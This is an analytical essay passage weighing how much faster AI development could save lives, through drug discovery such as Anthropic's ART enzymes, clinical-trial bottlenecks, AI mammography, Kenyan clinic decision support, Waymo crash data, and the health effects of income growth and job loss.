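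Anthropic made a bolder claim in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). Its new biology laboratory had AI agents search DNA databases for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that read an RNA molecule and build matching DNA. Biotechnology companies use these enzymes in many ways, and some microbes use them as a defense against viruses. The company's scientists gave the agents five examples. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes and chose 20 for a closer look. Anthropic estimates that an expert would have needed weeks or months.

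One AI agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside an odd-looking reverse transcriptase gene in jumbo phages, which are unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the new enzymes ARTs. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, says that the agents' transcripts show Claude reading the DNA directly and recognising the repeats as unusual. Amodei told the UN Security Council that the finding was "preliminary" but might lead to a new way of editing genes.

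Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, gives his account. He came across the enzymes in 2022, and a company he had advised included them in a 2023 patent filing that listed him as a co-inventor. His group drafted a paper but had not published it. He had used Claude for years and had shared drafts of the paper and his dissertation with it. The group had also analysed the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic's agents later used as evidence, and had told Claude what they found.

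Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biology team could not see them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic used his work. He now thinks it more likely that Anthropic's scientists knew more beforehand, and steered the search more, than the word "autonomous" suggests. Outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published the exact prompts. The transcripts are some evidence that Claude spotted the repeats, but they do not show how much the people who chose the enzymes, examples and database already knew. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior experts in the field.

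In judging the harm from delay, how much time Claude saved matters more than who deserves the credit. If Mestre is right that people had already found the enzymes and drafted a paper, Claude brought the discovery forward by very little. Amodei himself said that a Stanford team had independently described a comparable, though distinct, system. Still, the search seems to have been much faster than a person could manage, and a laboratory that can run many such searches may eventually find something nobody else has. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London called the agents' freedom to decide what was interesting "a real shift".

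He also said most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Nobody yet knows what ARTs do, and other scientists have not reviewed the paper. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, said the results do not demonstrate gene editing. If ARTs do edit genes, someone will still have to turn them into a treatment and take it through the same three phases of clinical trials as any other drug.

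Human scientists carried out all the laboratory experiments on ARTs. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, thinks robots are not close to doing the fiddly one-off experiments that a good student does almost by instinct. The dispute may also slow progress a little. Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before giving an AI their unpublished results, and Mestre, who had said that Claude changed the way he did science, is moving his projects to other companies' models.

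## How much faster could medicine advance with far more capable AI?

Drug companies have used AI mainly to speed up the work before human trials, and AI-assisted drugs still seem to fail in Phase II about as often as others. Far more capable AI might do much better. Amodei made the best-known forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), predicting that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

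Amodei defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and it could direct laboratory robots or tell human scientists which experiments to run. Within five to ten years of such a system existing, he expects medicine to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He thinks cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more and people might live to about 150. He says he used no rigorous method and many details will prove wrong.

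### Why Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up

Amodei guesses that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few broad tools, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR gene editing. Scientists make about one such discovery a year. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI scientists could pursue them at once. He therefore expects at least ten times as many of these discoveries a year.

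He doesn't expect a hundred times as many, because he thinks several things would hold back even a very intelligent AI:

- Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose among them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them well.
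- People set limits through laws, habits and ethics, including the rules for clinical trials.
- Nobody can get around the laws of physics.

He thinks the main obstacles in biology are slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of the body, with legal and social limits mattering more once trials begin. He thinks AI would gradually find ways around many of these, for example by replacing some animal experiments with better tests on cells.

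How much of the delay comes from trials depends on when one starts counting. Amodei points out that scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Researchers showed in 2012 that it could cut DNA at a chosen place, and regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for inherited blood disorders, eleven years later, in late 2023. If AI had cut the 25 years to two and a half, the whole process would have taken about 14 years instead of 36, but patients would still have waited eleven years after the discovery.

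Amodei's figure of a 95% cut in cancer death rates also goes beyond the trend he bases it on. He says these rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. At that pace, they would fall by 64% in another fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% cut would take almost 150 years. Even a 64% cut worldwide would prevent over six million deaths a year, based on Transformer's figure of more than 188,000 cancer deaths a week.

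### The case that intelligence is not the bottleneck

Emma Pierson, a professor who works on AI, would benefit if Amodei were right. She carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and she had her ovaries removed shortly before publishing *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* in The Atlantic in June 2026. Amodei mentored her when he worked on early cancer screening. She still hopes that more capable AI will be delayed, partly because she doubts it will cure cancer soon enough to help her.

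Pierson argues that cancer research suits AI less well than problems like chess. A chess program can play itself millions of times, try any move and see exactly who won. Mathematics and coding are similar. Cancer researchers have limited data, which comes from laboratory experiments and from trials that can go only as fast as patients' bodies respond. They can't ethically try whatever they like on patients, and their measurements give an incomplete picture of why cells become cancerous.

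She also thinks that doctors and scientists underuse the AI they already have. AlphaFold, for instance, has not yet transformed drug development, which suggests that something other than intelligence is limiting progress. This is weaker evidence against Amodei than it seems, because he imagines an AI that would design and direct experiments and learn from the results. Fewer people would need to learn how to use such a system, though its experiments would still be limited by how fast cells grow.

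In her paper *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky similarly argues that regulation, scarce data and the wrong financial incentives hold medicine back. She says that technology companies have long promised breakthroughs in healthcare and delivered little, and that cancer mortality has stayed largely flat even as biomedical knowledge has grown very fast. Her claim about mortality and Amodei's 2% yearly decline could both be true, because an ageing population can keep the number of deaths steady while the death rate at each age falls. The AI critic Gary Marcus agrees with much of Javorsky's paper and calls Amodei's claim about doubling lifespans "deluded".

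History partly supports the sceptics. From 1950 to about 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved roughly every nine years, a trend known as Eroom's law. Reading DNA and testing compounds became vastly cheaper over the same period, so faster tools did not by themselves bring more drugs per dollar. *Must AI cure cancer?*, from Faster, Please!, replies optimistically that AI could reverse the decline by finding promising targets earlier and matching patients to the right treatments.

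The economist Tyler Cowen takes a position between the two. In *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), he agrees with much of Amodei's essay but thinks human imperfections and legal and institutional constraints will slow progress more than Amodei expects.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Suppose that a drug takes twelve years to develop, five for discovery and seven for trials and review. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the five years become six months and the total falls to 7.5 years. The whole process is then only 1.6 times as fast. In general, if discovery takes up a fraction $f$ of the total time and AI speeds it up by a factor $s$, the overall speed-up is

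$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If developing a drug takes twelve years, with five for discovery and seven for trials, then even instant discovery would make the whole process only about 1.7 times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require finishing in 1.2 years, which is impossible while the trials take seven.

| Assumption | Discovery | Trials and review | Total | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
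| Starting point | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years | 1 |
| Discovery ten times faster | 0.5 | 7 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Discovery takes no time | 0 | 7 | 7 | 1.7 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials halved | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Discovery ten times faster, trials and review in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 8 |

Amodei thinks a delay of about a year per drug is achievable and compatible with his forecast of a "compressed century". That forecast therefore probably requires very fast trials as well as very good AI.

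More drugs could reach patients each year even if each one still took 7.5 years. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates and companies tested them all in parallel, ten times as many drugs would arrive each year. But every trial needs money and volunteers, so more successes per trial would be more valuable than more candidates. If AI doubled the success rates in both Phase II and Phase III, about 25 of every 100 drugs that enter trials would get through all three phases, instead of the usual six or seven.

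Success on the first attempt also saves time. Suppose a drug fails in Phase II after three years, and lessons from the failure lead to a better drug that takes 7.5 years. Patients would get it after more than ten years. If each attempt took 1.5 years, researchers could make six attempts in a row within a decade. Amodei assumes that medicine will need "a few tries", so the length of each try matters a great deal to his argument.

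### Can trials go faster?

Amodei's main reply to the bottleneck argument is that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He says the average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need large trials to tell whether it is worth taking.

A drug with a larger effect can be tested in a smaller trial. Suppose half of the patients with some disease survive for a year on existing treatment. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of a new drug that raises this to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raises it to 90%, they need about 20. A trial of 40 people is far easier to recruit and pay for than one of 3,200.

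A small trial still has to last long enough for the outcome to happen, a year per patient in this example. It is also bad at finding rare harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people. Someone dying of cancer might reasonably accept that uncertainty, but a healthy person taking a pill to prevent Alzheimer's probably should not.

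Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by using a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. For example, doctors can measure whether a tumour shrinks long before they know whether the patient lives longer. Amodei thinks reliable markers of ageing may be the most important thing researchers need to extend lifespans, because nobody can wait decades for each result. But a drug may improve the marker without helping the patient. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial in the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, and patients on two of the drugs died more often than those on placebo. AI might find better markers, but researchers would still need long-term results from real patients to check them.

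Covid-19 vaccines are the best evidence that the process can go much faster. Regulators authorised mRNA vaccines about nine months after the pandemic began, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. Companies overlapped stages they normally run in sequence, and governments paid for doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The vaccines were also highly effective against a disease that was spreading quickly, so enough volunteers caught it within months to show their benefit. That combination is rare, and a trial of a drug to prevent dementia would take years to show a benefit however much governments spent.

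Regulators have started to write rules for AI evidence, but they still require trials. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance for companies that use AI models to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It asks them to show that a model is credible for its intended use. Three months later the agency announced a plan to phase out animal testing for monoclonal antibodies and replace it partly with computer models. That could shorten the stage before human trials, but halving the length of the trials themselves would require larger changes.

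Governments and companies may also restrict the models that could help. Pierson notes that Anthropic at first stopped its Fable 5 model from answering most basic biology questions because it feared someone would use it to make a bioweapon. This made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker, earlier ones. A very capable model released before its developer has precise safeguards may therefore help medicine less than its abilities suggest.

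### What forecasters expect

AI company leaders tend to be optimistic. The cardiologist Eric Topol (2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman predicting that AI will help cure diseases at an unprecedented rate, and Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman predicting models that diagnose better than most expert clinicians within a couple of years. Topol finds these forecasts encouraging but vague about how they will be achieved. Suleyman's is easier to meet, since a better diagnosis can help a patient immediately if a treatment already exists.

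The cancer researcher Trey Ideker draws a similar distinction in an interview with Fortune (2025). He expects AI to match every patient to the best existing treatment by 2030, but he would bet against it designing new drugs in real time by then for patients whose tumours resist all existing treatments. He wants policymakers to connect the new computing power to hospital data.

More systematic forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the panel's mid-2026 estimates of how health would differ if AI progressed rapidly rather than slowly up to 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

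| Measure | Recent level | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

The gap in 2050 is about 1.1 million deaths a year, a little under 2% of all current annual deaths. Many forecasters doubted that drugs discovered by AI would do much to reduce these deaths in the near term. They blamed poverty and weak health systems, and several thought AI would help mainly by making people richer.

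The life-expectancy forecast is more ambitious than it looks. Among adults, the chance of dying in a given year roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving death rates at every age adds about eight years to life expectancy. Raising life expectancy from 79 to 95 this way would mean cutting death rates to about a quarter of their present level, and raising it to 150 would mean cutting them by a factor of several hundred. Doctors could hardly do that by curing diseases one at a time, and Amodei accepts that they would have to slow ageing itself. He points out that life expectancy nearly doubled in the twentieth century, but much of that gain came from saving children. Infectious diseases caused about a third of American deaths in 1900, according to OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026), and a child saved from one of them could gain sixty or seventy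 years.

Experts disagree widely about how much AI will change drug development. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports a survey of an expert panel in which the most optimistic quarter expected drugs discovered by AI to make up half of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, and the least optimistic quarter expected 10%. Sales are a poor guide to lives saved, since an expensive psoriasis drug can outsell a cheap malaria drug that prevents far more deaths.

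These forecasts also depend on how likely rapid progress is. The panel's organisers first reported that the average expert gave it a 23% chance by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute later corrected the wording, because the question had asked what share of the panel would eventually choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. Someone who thinks rapid progress is unlikely might still expect a quarter of the panel to choose it, so the 23% is weak evidence of how probable the experts think it is.

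Experts disagree even more with industry leaders about when the most capable systems will arrive. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away, though it might take much longer. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expects AGI in 2050, assuming it comes this century, and sees a one-in-four chance of it by 2039. AGI differs somewhat from Amodei's powerful AI, but if these experts are right, few people will take a drug invented by such a system within ten years.

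### Lives saved within ten years

Suppose instead that Amodei is right, powerful AI arrives two years from now, and it starts work on new drugs at once. Suppose the share of all deaths these drugs prevent then rises by one percentage point for each year after the first of them reaches patients. The earlier example of the effects of delay used the same rate and also assumed 62 million deaths a year. The table shows what happens by the end of the decade.

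| Time from starting a drug to reaching patients | Years of use within the decade | Deaths prevented | Extra deaths if AI arrives a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 years (trials as slow as now) | 0.5 | 0.08 million | 0.08 million |
| 4 years (trials and review halved) | 4 | 5.0 million | 2.2 million |
| 1.5 years (trials and review in one year) | 6.5 | 13 million | 3.7 million |

The totals depend heavily on the one-point rise, which is only an assumption. If four times as many drugs succeeded and the share of deaths prevented rose four times as fast, every total would be four times as large. The first row would still be only about 300,000 deaths prevented, because the drugs would arrive just before the decade ended. With slow trials, most of the benefit and most of the harm from a delay come after the decade.

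Clinical trials are now so slow that halving their length would save far more people within the decade than getting powerful AI a year earlier. Governments could do some of this without waiting for better AI, for example by paying for trials to overlap or agreeing on good surrogate endpoints in advance. They would have to be careful about safety, but drugs that have already been invented would also reach patients sooner.

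AI could also prevent deaths sooner by helping people get treatments that already exist. Doctors can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria, so finding more patients and getting drugs to them would save lives without a new discovery or trial. Amodei thinks AI could plan campaigns against disease better than people do. But he guesses that only about half of AI's health benefits would reach the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving. On that forecast, many of the people who most need the new treatments would still lack them at the end of that period.

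## Where does AI already prevent deaths in hospitals and on roads?

Radiologists, other clinicians and taxi passengers already use AI systems, some of which very probably save lives. The evidence is strongest for driverless cars, but researchers have mostly counted injuries because deaths are too rare to show a clear difference. In medicine, they have mostly used process measures, such as how many tumours doctors find or how many mistakes they make. Improvements in these measures reduce deaths only if the later steps in care also work. For example, finding a tumour early saves a patient's life only if the tumour would have killed her and earlier treatment works better than later treatment.

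### Breast cancer screening

In the MASAI trial, Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms (breast X-rays) read with or without AI. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the comparison group. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, according to Lund University. The software is narrow AI, and the trial began in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

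In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists using AI had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers (ICT&health, *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers*, 2026). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported on interval cancers, which doctors find between a clear screening and the next one. Radiologists missed some of these tumours at screening, and others grew quickly afterwards. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The difference was about 11 women, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

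The researchers designed the trial to show that screening with AI is no worse than the usual method, and it did. They acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), that they did not enrol enough women to show that it is better. The ecancer article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* therefore goes too far in claiming that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years.

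The evidence on detection is firmer. According to Epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening*, screening with AI caught 80.5% of all cancers found at screening or in the interval before the next one (its sensitivity), compared with 73.8% without AI. About 1.5% of healthy women in each group had a false alarm. Combined with the interval cancer rates, the sensitivity figures imply that radiologists found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, or about seven extra cancers for each interval cancer avoided. Some of the other six would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them early may still help. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have hurt anyone, and treating those does only harm.

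The published results do not include deaths, and showing a difference could take many years of follow-up. The saving in radiologists' time is more certain. Breast radiologists are scarce, and the researchers say the results could justify using AI, particularly in understaffed hospitals.

### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Narrow AI also reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis, often in places with no radiologist. Since 2021 the World Health Organization has recommended that screening programmes may use such software instead of human readers for people aged 15 and over. The software gives each X-ray a score, and health workers send people with high scores for a laboratory test. Researchers usually evaluate the software by checking how well its scores agree with the test results, so their studies measure detection and don't directly measure deaths.

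Whether a patient with tuberculosis survives depends on what happens after the X-ray. Suppose, for illustration, that software flags 90% of people with the disease, that 80% of those get the laboratory test, and that 80% of those who test positive finish their treatment. The programme then cures about 58% of the people it screens who have tuberculosis. Software that flagged 99% would raise this to 63%. Keeping the original software and improving both of the other steps to 90% would raise it to 73%.

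### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

The best evidence about general-purpose models comes from Penda Health, which runs low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma and usually no senior doctor to ask. Penda's assistant, AI Consult, checks the officer's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes. In the later of two studies, it ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024 and has since replaced several times.

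Penda and OpenAI ran the earlier study, which covered nearly 40,000 visits in 15 clinics, according to Devex's *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully*. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) reports that clinicians with the AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. At Penda alone, that would mean 29,000 fewer visits with treatment errors each year. These figures count errors rather than patient outcomes, and many patients recover despite a mistake.

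In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the assistant and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the other patients.

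Those raw percentages look better for the clinicians without AI, but the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without AI and only 90 saw one with it. After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the assistant may have made no difference. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients. Only six patients died in the whole trial, and detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

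The officers' work did improve. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had used AI. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would have missed on any other day. A specialist confirmed it and started treatment. A benefit like that could easily go undetected in a 14-day trial, because an untreated heart defect may not cause trouble for months.

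Better care inside clinics could save many lives. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries are among people who had already reached a clinic or hospital. Penda may also have been a hard place to show an improvement, because it already audits its clinicians and gives them feedback.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its driving system is much closer to narrow AI than to a chatbot. Waymo reports 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes causing serious injury or death, while its cars had about three. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, a difference of 841 crashes.

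Waymo does not report deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At a rate of about 37,000 US deaths per 3.2 trillion miles, average drivers would have about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet no safer than average would still have no deaths over that distance about one time in twenty. Koopman similarly calculates in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that it takes about 300 million miles without a death to show that a fleet has no more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

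Waymo has an interest in its cars looking safe, so a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is useful. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) uses federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024, with duplicates removed, and counts only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers still depended on Waymo for the mileage and on the companies' own crash reports.

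| Area | Crashes with any injury, to June 2026 (Waymo) | Crashes people would report to police, 2021–2024 (IIHS) |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% lower | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 90% lower | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 65% lower | 71% lower |
| Austin | 84% lower | 4% higher |
| Atlanta | 87% lower | Not covered |
| All areas | 82% lower | 68% lower |

The columns cover different years and kinds of crash, so their figures won't necessarily match. IIHS had little data for Austin, where Waymo was just starting.

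The human average includes people who are drunk or tired, or who drive old cars. It is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the taxis prevent if their passengers would otherwise have ridden with average drivers, but it exaggerates the gain for someone who would have driven sober in a new car. Newer cars explain little of the difference. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for people driving cars from 2018 to 2021. The effect of sobriety is harder to test because nobody has good figures for the miles that sober people drive.

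Driverless crashes also injure fewer people partly because the cars are often empty, which is not evidence of better driving. Using federal reports on all the driverless car companies, Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that about half of driverless crashes involved a car with nobody in it. Among fairly serious crashes, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of the human-driven ones. Counting only driverless cars with someone inside raised the first figure to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, and that crashes in which an airbag went off, which do not depend on passengers, also fell by 82%. Jang also found that in rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle only about an eighth as often as they were hit.

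Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. But at the crash rates Waymo reports, its taxis would have to drive more than five miles for each human-driven mile they replaced to cause as many injury crashes.

The results may not hold everywhere. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) notes that per-mile comparisons depend on the human benchmark, the place and the driving conditions. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on ordinary streets, because it has driven few motorway miles. Its cities also get little snow. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot tell whether their cars are as safe.

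Crash counts also miss dangerous driving that hurts nobody. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with its stop arms out and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Waymo had already updated its software to prevent its cars from passing stopped school buses, but most of the known violations happened after the update. In November American regulators opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

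These objections make the size of the benefit uncertain, but the benefit is probably real. RAND argued for selling self-driving cars early on the assumption that they would already be safer than the average driver, and Waymo's cars seem to meet that condition on the streets where they run.

### Ability or diffusion?

An AI system may save few lives because it does not work well enough, or because a lack of approval, money, staff or trust keeps it from reaching people. A pause in frontier AI would directly affect only the first of these limits.

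For self-driving cars, wider use matters far more than better technology. Waymo estimates that its taxis, which drive over four million miles a week, prevent one crash with a serious injury or death every eight days, or about 46 a year. That mileage is less than 0.01% of American driving. A perfect car would prevent only about a fifth more injury crashes per mile than Waymo's do now, but if Waymo's cars drove 1% of American miles, the benefit would be more than a hundred times as large. Some of that growth requires better driving, for example in snow, but the improvement would come mostly from driving systems, which a pause in general-purpose models need not affect.

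Clinics have a similar problem. *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* (Thitu, 2025) reports that early versions of AI Consult gave accurate advice, but clinicians had to ask for it and few did. Use rose when Penda built it into the normal visit. The model costs about four cents per patient, so price is hardly an obstacle. In the randomised trial, experts judged 92% of the most serious warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, yet clinicians followed only about 20% of them in full. The experts thought the clinicians' responses were unjustified in 72% of cases.

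OpenAI, which sells the models, calls this the "model-implementation gap". Its models' scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, doubled from GPT-4o to the later o3, while adoption stayed slow. If developers paused now, clinics could still use every model released since GPT-4o. A pause would do these patients little harm until clinics had caught up, and in the meantime, money spent on training staff or buying X-ray machines would probably save more of them than newer models would.

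The opposing argument is that better general models make AI easier to adopt. Older medical software followed rigid rules and needed a lot of data entry, which limited its use, whereas a language model can read ordinary notes. A more reliable model would also need less checking. About 4% of the serious warnings in the trial were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, and a clinician who sees a few bad warnings may start ignoring the good ones. If AI could safely read most mammograms alone, hospitals with too few radiologists could screen many more women. Better models might also write the software that connects them to hospital records, which small clinics can't afford to have built.

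This argument is stronger for places like Penda than for mammography or cars, where narrow systems already work well. Even at Penda, a better model would not pay for patients' medicine or bring them back for follow-up visits. Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and repeating their trial with a current one could test that expectation. At GPT-4o's price, the model would cost at most about $4,000 for 100,000 patients, but following them long enough to see who lived would cost much more.

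## Would faster growth help people's health more than lost jobs and pollution harm it?

AI could also save lives by making people richer. The second of the four premises applies here too, because faster AI development saves lives this way only if it raises incomes sooner. Faster development also puts people out of work and burns more fuel. Unemployment and pollution both kill people, so growth has to prevent more deaths than they cause.

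### How much growth, and how much health

Economists usually state AI's contribution as an addition to yearly productivity growth, which is roughly the growth in output per hour worked. Estimates differ more than twentyfold. Daron Acemoglu of MIT calculated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year, because he expects companies to find it profitable in only about 5% of tasks. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would make the American economy 1.5% larger by 2035. Anthropic estimated in November 2025, from how much time Claude's users seemed to save, that existing models could add 1.8 percentage points a year for a decade. In January 2026 it cut this to about one point after allowing for tasks that Claude gets wrong.

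These estimates are for AI that helps people do their present jobs. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could make economies grow by 10–20% a year. Nobody can check that against data yet. An economy growing that fast because machines do the work would presumably displace far more people than one growing by an extra 1%.

How income affects health is just as disputed. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. Life expectancy rises steeply with income among poor countries, where a little more money buys food and clean water, and then levels off among richer ones. But the curve had also moved upwards since the 1930s, so a country with a given income had a longer life expectancy than before. Preston attributed only 10–25% of the worldwide gain in life expectancy to higher incomes and the rest to things like vaccines and better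 hygiene.

Lant Pritchett and Lawrence Summers estimated in *Wealthier is Healthier* (1996) that a 10% rise in a poor country's income lowers infant mortality by 2–4%. The economists David Cutler, Angus Deaton and Adriana Lleras-Muney argued in 2006 that knowledge and public health matter more than income, and that richer people within a country are healthier partly because sick people earn less. The health benefit of extra income is more doubtful in rich countries. Americans are much richer than Spaniards but die several years younger. The economist Charles Jones likewise assumes, in his model of growth and catastrophic risk, that extra consumption is worth less to people the more they already have.

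A rough calculation shows how much the disagreement could matter for child deaths. It applies the middle of Pritchett and Summers's range to the five million children under five who die each year, and assumes that AI speeds up growth in poor countries as much as anywhere else. If growth is 1.8 points higher each year, incomes are about 20% higher after a decade and child deaths about 5% lower. A one-year delay then leads to about 250,000 more child deaths over the ten years, compared with about 9,000 using Acemoglu's figure. Both totals are probably too high, since poor countries may adopt AI late.

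### What happens to people who lose their jobs

The best-known evidence on job loss and death comes from Pennsylvania. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) matched the state's quarterly employment and earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s to Social Security death records for 1980 to 2006. It studied displaced workers, who lose their jobs because their employer cuts back. People who are already ill are more likely to quit or get fired, so simply comparing the employed with the unemployed would make job loss appear to cause illnesses that actually led to it. Studying mass layoffs reduces this problem because many healthy people lose their jobs in them too.

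Among men who had been with their employer for a long time, death rates in the year after displacement were 50–100% higher than otherwise expected. The effect shrank quickly, but twenty years later the men's yearly risk of death was still 10–15% higher. Sullivan and von Wachter calculated in an earlier version of the study, *Mortality, Mass-Layoffs, and Career Outcomes*, that a worker displaced at 40 would lose about 1.5 years of life if the increase lasted.

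Few 40-year-olds die in any given year, so doubling their death rate adds few deaths that year. If three in 1,000 would normally die, doubling the rate means three more deaths per 1,000 displaced workers. But the extra risk lasts for many years. A million workers displaced at 40 would lose 1.5 million life-years in total, about as many as if 21,000 small children had died.

These men worked in a state that was losing its heavy industry, so their skills were worth little elsewhere, and Americans often lose their health insurance along with their jobs. Both could make the effect unusually large. But administrative data from the Netherlands, which has a more generous welfare state, also show a sizeable effect of job loss on mortality.

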